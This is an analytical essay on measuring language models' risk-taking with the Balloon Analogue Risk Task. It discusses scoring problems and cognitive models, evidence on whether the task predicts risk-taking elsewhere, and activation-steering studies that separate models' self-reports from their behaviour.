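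*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* asks the model in advance how many times it will pump. This takes only 30 answers per game, whereas a model that always inflates gives about 855 in CogBench's version. The model also doesn't need a count of its pumps so far.

When the model chooses its number of pumps in advance, an always-inflating model would get a definite score, provided that it asks for the maximum or more. The researcher should record the number as given, even if it is 500, and also record it with any number above the range counted as N. But a model that bursts every balloon when asked about one pump at a time may well ask for 30 pumps in advance. Its bursts would then be more likely to come from the repeated question or a preference for one digit than from a taste for risk, so it is worth running both versions of the task on the same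 model.

The usual objection to naming a number is that it makes the choice more deliberate and less emotional. De Groot explains that the delay between decision and outcome may have this effect, and may also weaken the impact of a burst. Young and McCoy's second experiment, with 54 students, supports this concern. Students who learned of a burst only after the balloon had fully inflated let their balloons grow to 1,075 units, compared with 846 for those who saw it at once, although this difference had nearly disappeared by the end. However, De Groot also cites a study of the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task, a similar game with hidden explosions, in which delaying the news made no difference.

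The two versions of the task give a language model different text. In the step-by-step version, the prompt may include a growing number of points and many of the model's own earlier answers, which are absent when the model names a number of pumps in advance. Researchers should therefore not assume that the two scores agree, even though it is doubtful that a language model feels anything like the tension of a growing balloon.

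De Groot also describes rigged games, an idea that goes back to Slovic's work in 1966. The player believes that a balloon can burst at any time, but the program lets it survive until the last possible pump, so the player can always stop first. A few balloons burst early to keep the game believable. But with too few bursts, players may become bolder than in an ordinary game. On a rigged blue balloon, we could watch an always-inflating model pump past every sensible stopping point, which is stronger evidence that it always inflates than a burst on the tenth pump.

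### The chance of stopping at each pump

A researcher can also treat every pump as a separate chance to stop. For example, the chance of stopping after 20 pumps is the share of balloons that the player collected at that point, out of all those that survived 20 pumps. Calculating this share for every number of pumps gives a curve. This method uses data from burst balloons up to the moment they burst, and it doesn't assume that the player's intended stopping points follow a particular distribution.

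For an always-inflating model, every point on the curve is zero, but zero stops in 10 pumps is much weaker evidence than zero stops in 1,000. In one CogBench game of 30 balloons, such a model averages 28.5 inflations per balloon, or 855 in total. If it had a fixed chance s of stopping before each pump, the chance of seeing no stops would be

(1 − s)⁸⁵⁵.

This falls to 5% when s is about 0.35%, so 0.35% is the 95% upper bound. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of pumps.

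A 0.35% chance of stopping at each pump adds up over many pumps. If no blue balloon burst early, a model with that chance would collect about 36% of them before the 128th pump. The record of one game therefore cannot rule out that the model would sometimes stop.

There is also little evidence about the decisions that matter most, those made with a lot to lose, because few balloons survive that long. Of the 855 pumps, only about 32 come after a blue balloon has survived 100 pumps. For those decisions alone, the upper bound is about 9% per pump.

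These bounds assume that the pumps are independent, which is not true at temperature zero. If CogBench's program repeated an unchanged question throughout each balloon, the 855 pumps would contain at most 30 separate answers, one per balloon, and the upper bound would be about 9.5% per balloon instead of 0.35% per pump. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran ten games per model, but the resulting 8,550 pumps do not reduce the bound tenfold if many of the prompts are alike.

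To estimate the probability that a model stops, a researcher would have to sample its answers at a temperature above zero. At temperature zero, it makes more sense to vary the wording of the prompt and report how many versions led the model to stop.

### Reading the probability of "inflate"

A researcher can read the probability of each answer directly from any model whose weights are available to download, but companies often do not provide these probabilities for models that cannot be downloaded.

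The researcher writes a prompt for every stage of a balloon, from no pumps to N − 1, and records the probability that the model answers "inflate". No balloon has to burst, so nothing hides the later choices. If these probabilities are p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, the average number of pumps the model would make with random sampling, if no balloon burst early, is

p₀ + p₀p₁ + p₀p₁p₂ + …

with one term for each possible pump.

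This score can separate models that make the same choices at temperature zero. Suppose one model gives "inflate" a probability of 99% at every stage, while another starts at 99% and falls steadily to 60% after 100 pumps. If neither probability drops below 50%, both models burst every balloon. The second model becomes much less inclined to pump as the stakes rise, but the researcher can see this only in the probabilities.

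A preference for one digit affects the probabilities as much as it affects the answers, so the researcher still has to swap the labels. The study should also report the combined probability of the two valid answers, "inflate" and "skip". If it is only a few per cent, the model would usually have written something else, and the ratio between the two may be a poor guide to how it normally plays.

The probability of inflating is harder to measure in models that reason before they answer. Such a model's written reasoning has usually determined its choice by the time it reaches the final digit, so the probability measured at that digit will be close to 0 or 1. The researcher would have to let the model reason many times about the same balloon and count how often it decides to inflate.

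### Models of the player

None of these scores explains why a player stops. Thomas Wallsten, Timothy Pleskac and Carl Lejuez tried to separate the reasons by comparing mathematical models in *Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task* (2005). In the best model, players mistakenly treat every pump as equally risky and choose a target number of pumps before they start.

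The model has four parameters, or adjustable numbers. Two of them, α and μ, describe learning. The player begins as if they had already seen μ pumps, of which α succeeded, and adds the real pumps to that total after each balloon. The believed chance of a burst is then

b = 1 − (α + successful pumps so far)/(μ + all pumps so far).

A player with α = 98 and μ = 100 starts out believing that each pump has a 2% chance of bursting the balloon. If the first balloon bursts on the tenth pump, this estimate rises to 2.7%. A player with α = 9.8 and μ = 10 also starts at 2%, but the same burst raises its estimate to 6% because its starting belief rests on fewer imagined pumps.

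The third parameter, γ, represents how much the player values gains. It sets the target:

target = −γ/ln(1 − b).

If every pump really did have the same chance b of bursting the balloon, a player with γ = 1 would earn the most points on average. With b at 2%, the target would be about 49 pumps, and a player with γ = 0.5 would aim for half as many. The fourth parameter, β, is consistency. The chance that the player makes pump i is

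1/(1 + exp(β(i − target))).

When β is zero, the player is equally likely to pump or stop at each step, and when β is large, the player nearly always stops at the target. Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez found that γ correlated well with the risks people reported taking outside the laboratory.

Different combinations of parameters can produce the same play. A player who stops at 28 pumps might have γ = 1 and believe the burst chance is 3.5%, or have γ = 0.5 and believe it is 1.8%. Only changes in the player's pumping from balloon to balloon can distinguish the two explanations, and a typical game has just 30 balloons in which to observe them.

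Researchers could not estimate the learning parameters, α and μ, reliably. Cavanagh and colleagues report that the two are highly correlated, and that only γ and β reached stable values when they fitted all four parameters at the group level. *Cognitive model decomposition of the BART* (2011) uses a simpler model without learning that keeps only γ and β, and its simulations show that researchers can recover both accurately. But this model assumes that the player's belief about the chance of a burst stays fixed. If the researcher assumes the wrong belief, the error will distort the estimate of γ, and a language model that misjudges the odds could appear risk-seeking.

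Researchers have since tried to put learning back into the models. In *The Exponential Weight Updating Model*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue that earlier models were either too simple or hard to recover, and propose a replacement that did better in their tests. In *The Scaled Target Learning Model*, Zhou, Myung and Pitt also describe learning across balloons as hard to model and propose another solution.

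These models can detect differences that ordinary scores miss. *Mathematical Modeling of Risk-Taking in Bipolar Disorder* (Lasagna, Pleskac and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people with bipolar disorder to healthy volunteers on a 20-balloon task. The groups did not differ in adjusted average, points or bursts. But a five-parameter model derived from Park and colleagues' model indicated that people with bipolar disorder played less consistently.

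It is less certain that the parameters measure stable traits. Wichary, Pachur and colleagues (2017), in *Response*, fitted a four-parameter model to an experiment in which the first three balloons burst either very early or rather late. Early bursts made players more pessimistic about the balloons, as expected. They also raised the estimate of γ, though the increase was clear only among younger adults. The parameter γ is supposed to represent the player's own attitude to gains, which luck on three balloons should not change much.

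This approach also fails for a model that always inflates. In one CogBench game, such a model bursts 30 balloons in 855 pumps, so a researcher might set its believed burst chance at 3.5%. A γ of 5 then gives a target of 140 pumps and a γ of 10 gives 280, and both predict that every balloon will burst. *A cognitive modeling analysis of risk in sequential choice tasks* (Guan, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) used a prior that allowed any γ from 0 to 10. With that prior, the estimate for an always-inflating model would be around 7 or 8 simply because the prior stops at 10.

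Guan and colleagues also removed players who did not seem to be engaging with the game. Eleven of their 56 players fell below a cut-off for consistency, and another three collected immediately on every balloon. These rules are sensible for people in a paid online study, but applied to language models, they could remove the behaviour the study set out to describe.

### Scoring the reaction to a burst

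In *The assessment of affective decision-making*, Sambol, Suleyman and Ball (2024) tested a score based on what players do after a loss. It compares the number of pumps on a burst balloon with the number on the next balloon, if the player collects that one. More pumps after a burst are supposed to indicate an impulsive attempt to win back the loss, and fewer pumps to indicate that the player has learned from it.

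Sambol and colleagues gave 184 adults the balloon game, the Iowa Gambling Task and the Columbia Card Task. Neither the usual adjusted average nor the new score for the balloon game had a meaningful relationship with the other two games. They suggest this may be because the balloon game involves unknown odds while the other two involve known ones, or because its random bursts give each player a different experience. A new score did help with the card game, where the number of cards turned over and a measure of how well players adjusted to good and bad odds were both related to the Iowa task, but not significantly to each other.

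Censoring also distorts the score for reactions to a burst. If a player intends 64 pumps on every blue balloon and never reacts to a burst, the balloons that burst do so after 32.5 pumps on average, and the player collects the others after 64. The score therefore shows an increase of 31.5 pumps after a burst, as if the player were chasing losses. For any player who always intends t pumps, the expected increase is (t − 1)/2, so the score partly measures the same thing as the adjusted average.

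An always-inflating model never collects a balloon after a burst, so this score is undefined for it as well.

### A reporting standard

Since no single score works for every kind of player, a study should report enough for readers to recognise the kind of play behind the numbers. For each model, that means:

1. The distribution of pumps for each balloon type, with burst and collected balloons shown separately.
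2. The share of balloons burst, for each type.
3. The points banked per balloon, for each type.
4. The average inflations for each type, and whether they include the pump that bursts the balloon.
5. The adjusted average for each type, with the number of unburst balloons behind it.
6. The rule for undefined scores, which the researcher should choose before running any models.

The next table shows the expected report for three models that each play 100 blue balloons. The second model is the even-odds player from the earlier comparison of six strategies.

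| | Always stops at 38 | Skips or bursts, at even odds | Always inflates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it stops | Always at 38 | Always at 0 | Never |
| Share burst | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Points per balloon | 26.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average inflations | 32.5 | 32.3 | 64.5 |
| Adjusted average | 38 | 0 | None |
| Unburst balloons | 70 | 50 | 0 |

Average inflations barely separate the first two models, but any other line in the table does.

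Publishing the full record would be better still, with one line per balloon giving its type, burst point, number of pumps and outcome. For 40 models playing ten games each, this is only 12,000 lines. Other researchers could then calculate every score described here that relies on ordinary play, including the censored estimates.

When a model's adjusted average is undefined, the safest rule is to leave it blank and never replace it with zero. The model should stay in every comparison that uses another score. If the study compares groups by adjusted average, it should state how many models in each group don't have one.

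## Does the score predict how a model takes risks elsewhere?

The score is of little use if it describes only how a player treats balloons. Coda-Forno and colleagues relied on the 2002 study for evidence that the game reflects risk-taking in real life. According to De Groot's summary, bolder players in that study reported more drug use, gambling, unsafe sex and stealing. Later research on people found much weaker support for this link, and researchers have only begun to look for a similar link in language models.

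### What the game predicts in people

Researchers usually express a link between two measures as a correlation, r, which is 0 when the measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. With the 86 players in the 2002 study, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant. A study of that size can easily miss a weak link or, by chance, make one look strong.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* (Frey, Pantoja and Lob, 2026) combined 1,667 results from 220 studies with 51,932 participants. The table shows the correlations from the preprint. The last column converts each correlation into the probability that, of two people, the one who scores higher in the balloon game also scores higher on the other measure. If the two scores were unrelated, this would be 50%. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell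 curve.

| Other measure | Correlation with the balloon game | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|
| The same game, played again | 0.54 | 68% |
| Cognitive ability | 0.12 | 54% |
| Impulsivity and sensation seeking | 0.07 | 52% |
| Risk-taking in real life | 0.02 | 51% |
| Other measures of risk-taking | 0.00 | 50% |

Frey and colleagues call the first correlation satisfactory. People who play twice keep roughly the same order, so the game measures something fairly stable about them. But their scores are almost unrelated to the risks they take elsewhere. Groups that should differ in risk-taking also differed in score by an average of only a tenth of a standard deviation.

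Noise in the game cannot explain these results. A test with a retest correlation of 0.54 can still correlate with another measure at up to about 0.73. Correcting for the noise raises the correlation with real-life risk-taking only from 0.02 to about 0.03.

In Frey and colleagues' 2024 poster, which used a somewhat different set of 296 studies, the correlations with other risk measures and with actual risk-taking were both 0.01, and both intervals fell within ±0.09.

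According to the poster, researchers use 27 different scores, including the money earned, the number of bursts and the average time between pumps. Having so many to choose from makes isolated positive results less convincing. If a researcher tried 27 unrelated scores on data with no real link, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold would be 75%. The actual scores overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

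Some versions of the game may predict particular behaviours even if the average is near zero. Results varied considerably between studies, and six of 18 alternative scores gave detectably different results from the original one. Researchers would still have to show that the version they use predicts the behaviour they are interested in. CogBench's version has fewer balloons, no pictures and a different main score, so even strong results from the human game would not have validated it.

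### Learning and arithmetic in the score

The links may be weak partly because players have to learn how the balloons behave. Economists call a decision risky when the person knows the odds and uncertain when they don't. De Groot points out that players start the balloon game under uncertainty and get closer to knowing the odds as they see more balloons burst. Researchers can't tell when this change happens, and the timing probably differs between people. A low score can therefore come from slow learning as easily as from caution.

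People can be good at decisions with known odds and bad at decisions with unknown odds, or the reverse. De Groot cites studies in which patients with Parkinson's disease had difficulty only when they knew the odds, while people with obsessive-compulsive disorder had difficulty only when they didn't. If a game moves from one kind of decision to the other partway through, its score combines performance on both.

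De Groot also objects that each pump changes the average payoff as well as the risk. To show that someone likes risk, a researcher has to offer a safer and a riskier option with the same average payoff. The ordinary game doesn't do this:

| Stopping point on a blue balloon | Average points | Standard deviation of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 21.9 | 11.6 |
| 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 100 | 21.9 | 41.3 |

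A player who moves from 28 pumps to 64 accepts more risk but also earns more on average, so we can't tell whether they wanted the risk or the earnings. A direct choice between stopping at 28 and stopping at 100 would be a fair test, because average earnings are the same and only the risk differs.

Most people stop well short of 64 pumps, so taking more risk usually earns them more points. Going from 30 pumps to 50 raises the average from 23 points to 30.5. A higher score can therefore be a sign of competence. De Groot reports that some players, often with a background in science or engineering, work out the best strategy without help and repeatedly ask for 64 pumps. Their answers reflect cognitive ability. This fits the meta-analysis, in which the game correlated more strongly with cognitive ability than with any measure of risk-taking, although all of these correlations were weak.

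The problem may be worse for language models that are good at mathematics. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked models to choose between a sure payment and a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $10. The models often treated this as a maths problem and picked whichever option paid more on average. Models that behaved very differently in other tests therefore got the same score. Differences appeared only when the prize was $1,000 or more. A capable model that knows the range of points at which a balloon can burst could likewise answer 64, whatever its attitude to risk.

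### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can alter a language model's internal activity to make it bolder in one task, then check whether it also becomes bolder in another, which is impossible with people. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with activation-steering patterns in four models, each with only seven or eight billion parameters.

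The researchers measured behaviour with their balloon game, in which the model chooses the number of pumps in advance, and with the Columbia Card Task. The card prompt gave the points at stake and the number of loss cards among 32 face-down cards, and the model answered with how many cards it would turn over. The score for both tasks was how strongly the model favoured answers in the upper half of the range.

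The researchers collected self-reports with two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory contains 44 statements about personality, none of which mentions risk. The researchers combined the answers into a profile typical of risk-takers: outgoing and open to experience, but low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the second questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as taking a skydiving class. The models answered the questionnaires separately from the games, so their answers could not influence their play.

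Kocielnik and colleagues built the patterns in nine ways. In most, they gave the model two opposite texts, recorded its activity for each and subtracted one recording from the other. In two others, they showed the model many rounds of a game and compared its activity in rounds where it favoured high numbers with its activity in rounds where it favoured low ones.

They then added each pattern to the model's activity in one run, subtracted it in another, and compared the results. An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and clearly larger than the effects of random patterns. Each case in the table is one combination of a pattern, a model, and a game or questionnaire.

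| Source of the pattern | Example | Cases in which behaviour changed | Cases in which self-reports changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits (five methods) | A person who seeks thrills, against one who avoids them | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices (two methods) | Rounds with high answers, against rounds with low ones | 16 of 16 | Typical effect no larger than chance |
| Instructions for the game (two methods) | "Take maximum risks", against "Be extremely cautious" | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

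The trait patterns made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not make them take more risks. Even at eight times the standard strength, the trait patterns' average effects on behaviour were no larger than those of random patterns. Patterns from the models' own choices had by far the largest effects on behaviour, about seven times those of the game instructions, but hardly changed how the models described themselves.

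Only the game instructions changed both. But after the researchers removed surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, the effect on behaviour was no longer clearly larger than chance at any strength they tried.

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a pattern that changed behaviour with the reverse of one that changed self-reports. In 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, this made the model play more boldly while describing itself as more cautious, or the other way round. An auditor who only asked such a model about its attitude to risk would misjudge how it behaves.

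People, like language models, show a gap between what they say about risk and what they do. In a large study of people cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, questionnaires about risk agreed with one another, but behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other.

### Does boldness carry over to another game?

The patterns from the models' own choices matter most for the balloon score. Adding one pattern built from balloon choices, rather than subtracting it, multiplied the odds of a high answer by about five in the balloon game but raised them by only about 3% in the card game. Across both methods, both games and all four models, the patterns kept 7% of their effect when the researchers used them in the other game (95% interval 3% to 13%).

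If one internal setting controlled how bold these four models were, a pattern that strongly changed play in one game should also have clearly changed play in the other. The result is therefore evidence against a general risk trait in these models. If boldness doesn't carry over from balloons to cards, a balloon score is unlikely to predict how a model would handle an investment.

However, the patterns may not have captured boldness well. A model probably turns over more cards when a round has few loss cards, so the pattern may partly represent good odds instead of a willingness to gamble. If so, there is no reason to expect it to affect how many times a model pumps a balloon. Kocielnik and colleagues removed cues from wording, quantities and answer format, and 74% of the effect on behaviour remained, but those cues don't fully account for what makes a round favourable.

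Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, built a pattern by comparing rounds in which a model bet more than usual for its balance and the stage of the game with rounds in which it bet less. They then tried patterns from three betting games on one model, Gemma-2-9B. In three of four tests, patterns from one game shifted play in another in the predicted direction. In the fourth, a roulette-style game, the model already took the gamble 82% of the time, so it had little room to become bolder. The researchers had left out two further tests because the patterns involved were nearly unrelated, and the experiment as a whole fell just short of the success rate they had set in advance.

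These results give more support to a general trait, but they don't necessarily contradict the 7%. Lee and colleagues checked whether play moved in the right direction, while Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much of the effect remained. Both findings could hold if only a small effect carries over, because play would still move in the right direction.

Steering also cannot show whether some ordinary models are generally more cautious than others. A company might train a model to be careful in many kinds of task, and the model might learn caution separately for each one. It would then be cautious in almost all of them without a single internal pattern controlling its caution. Steering may also push a model into states that never occur in normal use.

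The study by Kocielnik and colleagues has other limits. The models were small and had to give one short answer without reasoning first, and their balloon scores are based on replies they would rarely have given. Larger models that reason before acting might apply the same principle to balloons and cards, but the researchers could not test this because steering requires access to a model's internal activity.

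### Newer models in other tasks

Other studies compare unaltered models, including much larger ones, and find large and steady differences between them within a single game. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had six leading models play poker in 30 sessions of 100 hands. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%.

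Four of the six models played much the same way against a mixed table. GPT-5.4 became bolder, and Gemini-3.1-Pro, the most cautious, became even more cautious. The models also differed in how they responded when the researchers raised the compulsory bets from 10 chips to 200 without giving players more chips. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 entered fewer hands and raised less often, but Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly changed.

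Poker has the same weakness as the balloon game as a measure of risk-taking, because skill affects how often a player should bet. At the mixed table, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini-3.1-Pro won 8%, so entering more hands may have been partly good judgment. The study also covers only one game, so it cannot show whether a model that plays poker boldly takes risks elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence that attitudes to risk carry over between tasks. Their three tasks were flying a drone through wind, deciding how urgently patients need treatment and dividing money between investments. They recorded how dangerous a model thought each situation was and measured how boldly it acted at a given level of perceived danger. Misjudging the odds therefore does not automatically make a model look bold, whereas it can in the balloon game.

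Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the rankings in the three tasks (a value of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1), but only after leaving out one of the six models. With all six, the value falls to about 0.62, which is not statistically significant with so few models. The excluded model, Grok 4, took the most risk with the drone and the least with patients and investments, so a buyer who had tested it only on the drone would have wrongly expected it to take risks in a hospital.

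Fish and colleagues compared more models and got mixed results. They tested 54 and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough. Each model answered two questionnaires about risk, including DOSPERT, and chose between sure payments and gambles. It also gave advice on dilemmas people had written about their own lives, such as whether to quit a job and train for a new career.

The questionnaires predicted how risky a model's advice was. A model that scored one point higher on DOSPERT's seven-point scale recommended the riskier option about five percentage points more often. Five newer models roughly followed the same trend. The gambles did not predict the advice, even when the prizes were large enough to reveal differences between models.

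This need not conflict with the finding by Kocielnik and colleagues that changing a model's self-report doesn't change its behaviour. Giving advice is closer to answering a questionnaire than to playing a game, because in both cases the model expresses a view about risk in words without staking anything. The two studies agree on gambling, where Fish and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and its choices between gambles. Most Claude models, for instance, gave fairly adventurous answers on DOSPERT but made cautious choices with large sums. Claude Opus 5 responded favourably to whitewater rafting, yet chose a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average.

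Fish and colleagues did not include the balloon game, but it is more like those gambles than like a questionnaire. If its results follow the same pattern, its score will be a poor guide to the advice a model gives.

An older comparison suggests that knowing the odds matters for models too. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave five models the Iowa Gambling Task, where players must discover the odds, and the Cambridge Gambling Task, which states them. In the Iowa task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reacted more strongly to losses than people did. In the Cambridge task, the same three were more willing than people to take risks. They could therefore seem cautious or bold depending on which task a researcher used. The balloon game combines both conditions, so its score could depend on how quickly a model learns the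 odds.

Small changes to the rules can affect a model's risk-taking more than a change of game. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B play a slot machine on which it would lose 10% of each bet on average. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first choice of bet, and in 85% when it could choose again before every round, with the same maximum bet. It usually stopped after its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the bet.

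This difference resembles the one between naming a number of pumps in advance and deciding before each pump. Kocielnik and colleagues tested the same Llama model only by having it name a number in advance, so its score may not even predict how it would play an ordinary balloon game.

The instructions also had a large effect. In an investment game with six models, Lee and colleagues found that encouraging models to set their own profit goals raised bankruptcies from about 19% to 36% of games. Telling them to maximise their reward made no difference. In CogBench's balloon task, models are told to score as many points as possible, so the results may not apply to a model that sets its own target.

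A model's maker also doesn't reliably predict how bold the model is. Gemini models were cautious in several of these studies. Gemini 1.5 Pro placed the lowest bets in the Cambridge task, Gemini-3.1-Pro was the most careful poker player, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turned down both rafting and the $10 million gamble. OpenAI's models were less uniform. GPT-5.4 was the boldest at poker, while Fish and colleagues chose GPT 5.6 Terra as their example of a cautious adviser. Both the model versions and the tasks differ, so we can't tell which caused the difference in boldness.

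None of these comparisons of unaltered models includes the balloon game. To test whether its score predicts risk-taking elsewhere, researchers would have to give the game and several other risk tasks to the same large group of models. With only six models, a correlation has to reach 0.81 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.37 for 29. Fish and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to get similar scores, so even 29 models may provide less evidence than 29 unrelated ones would. The researchers should also state the range and bursting rule in the prompt. Otherwise, a correlation between the balloon game and another task might only show that some models learn the odds faster.
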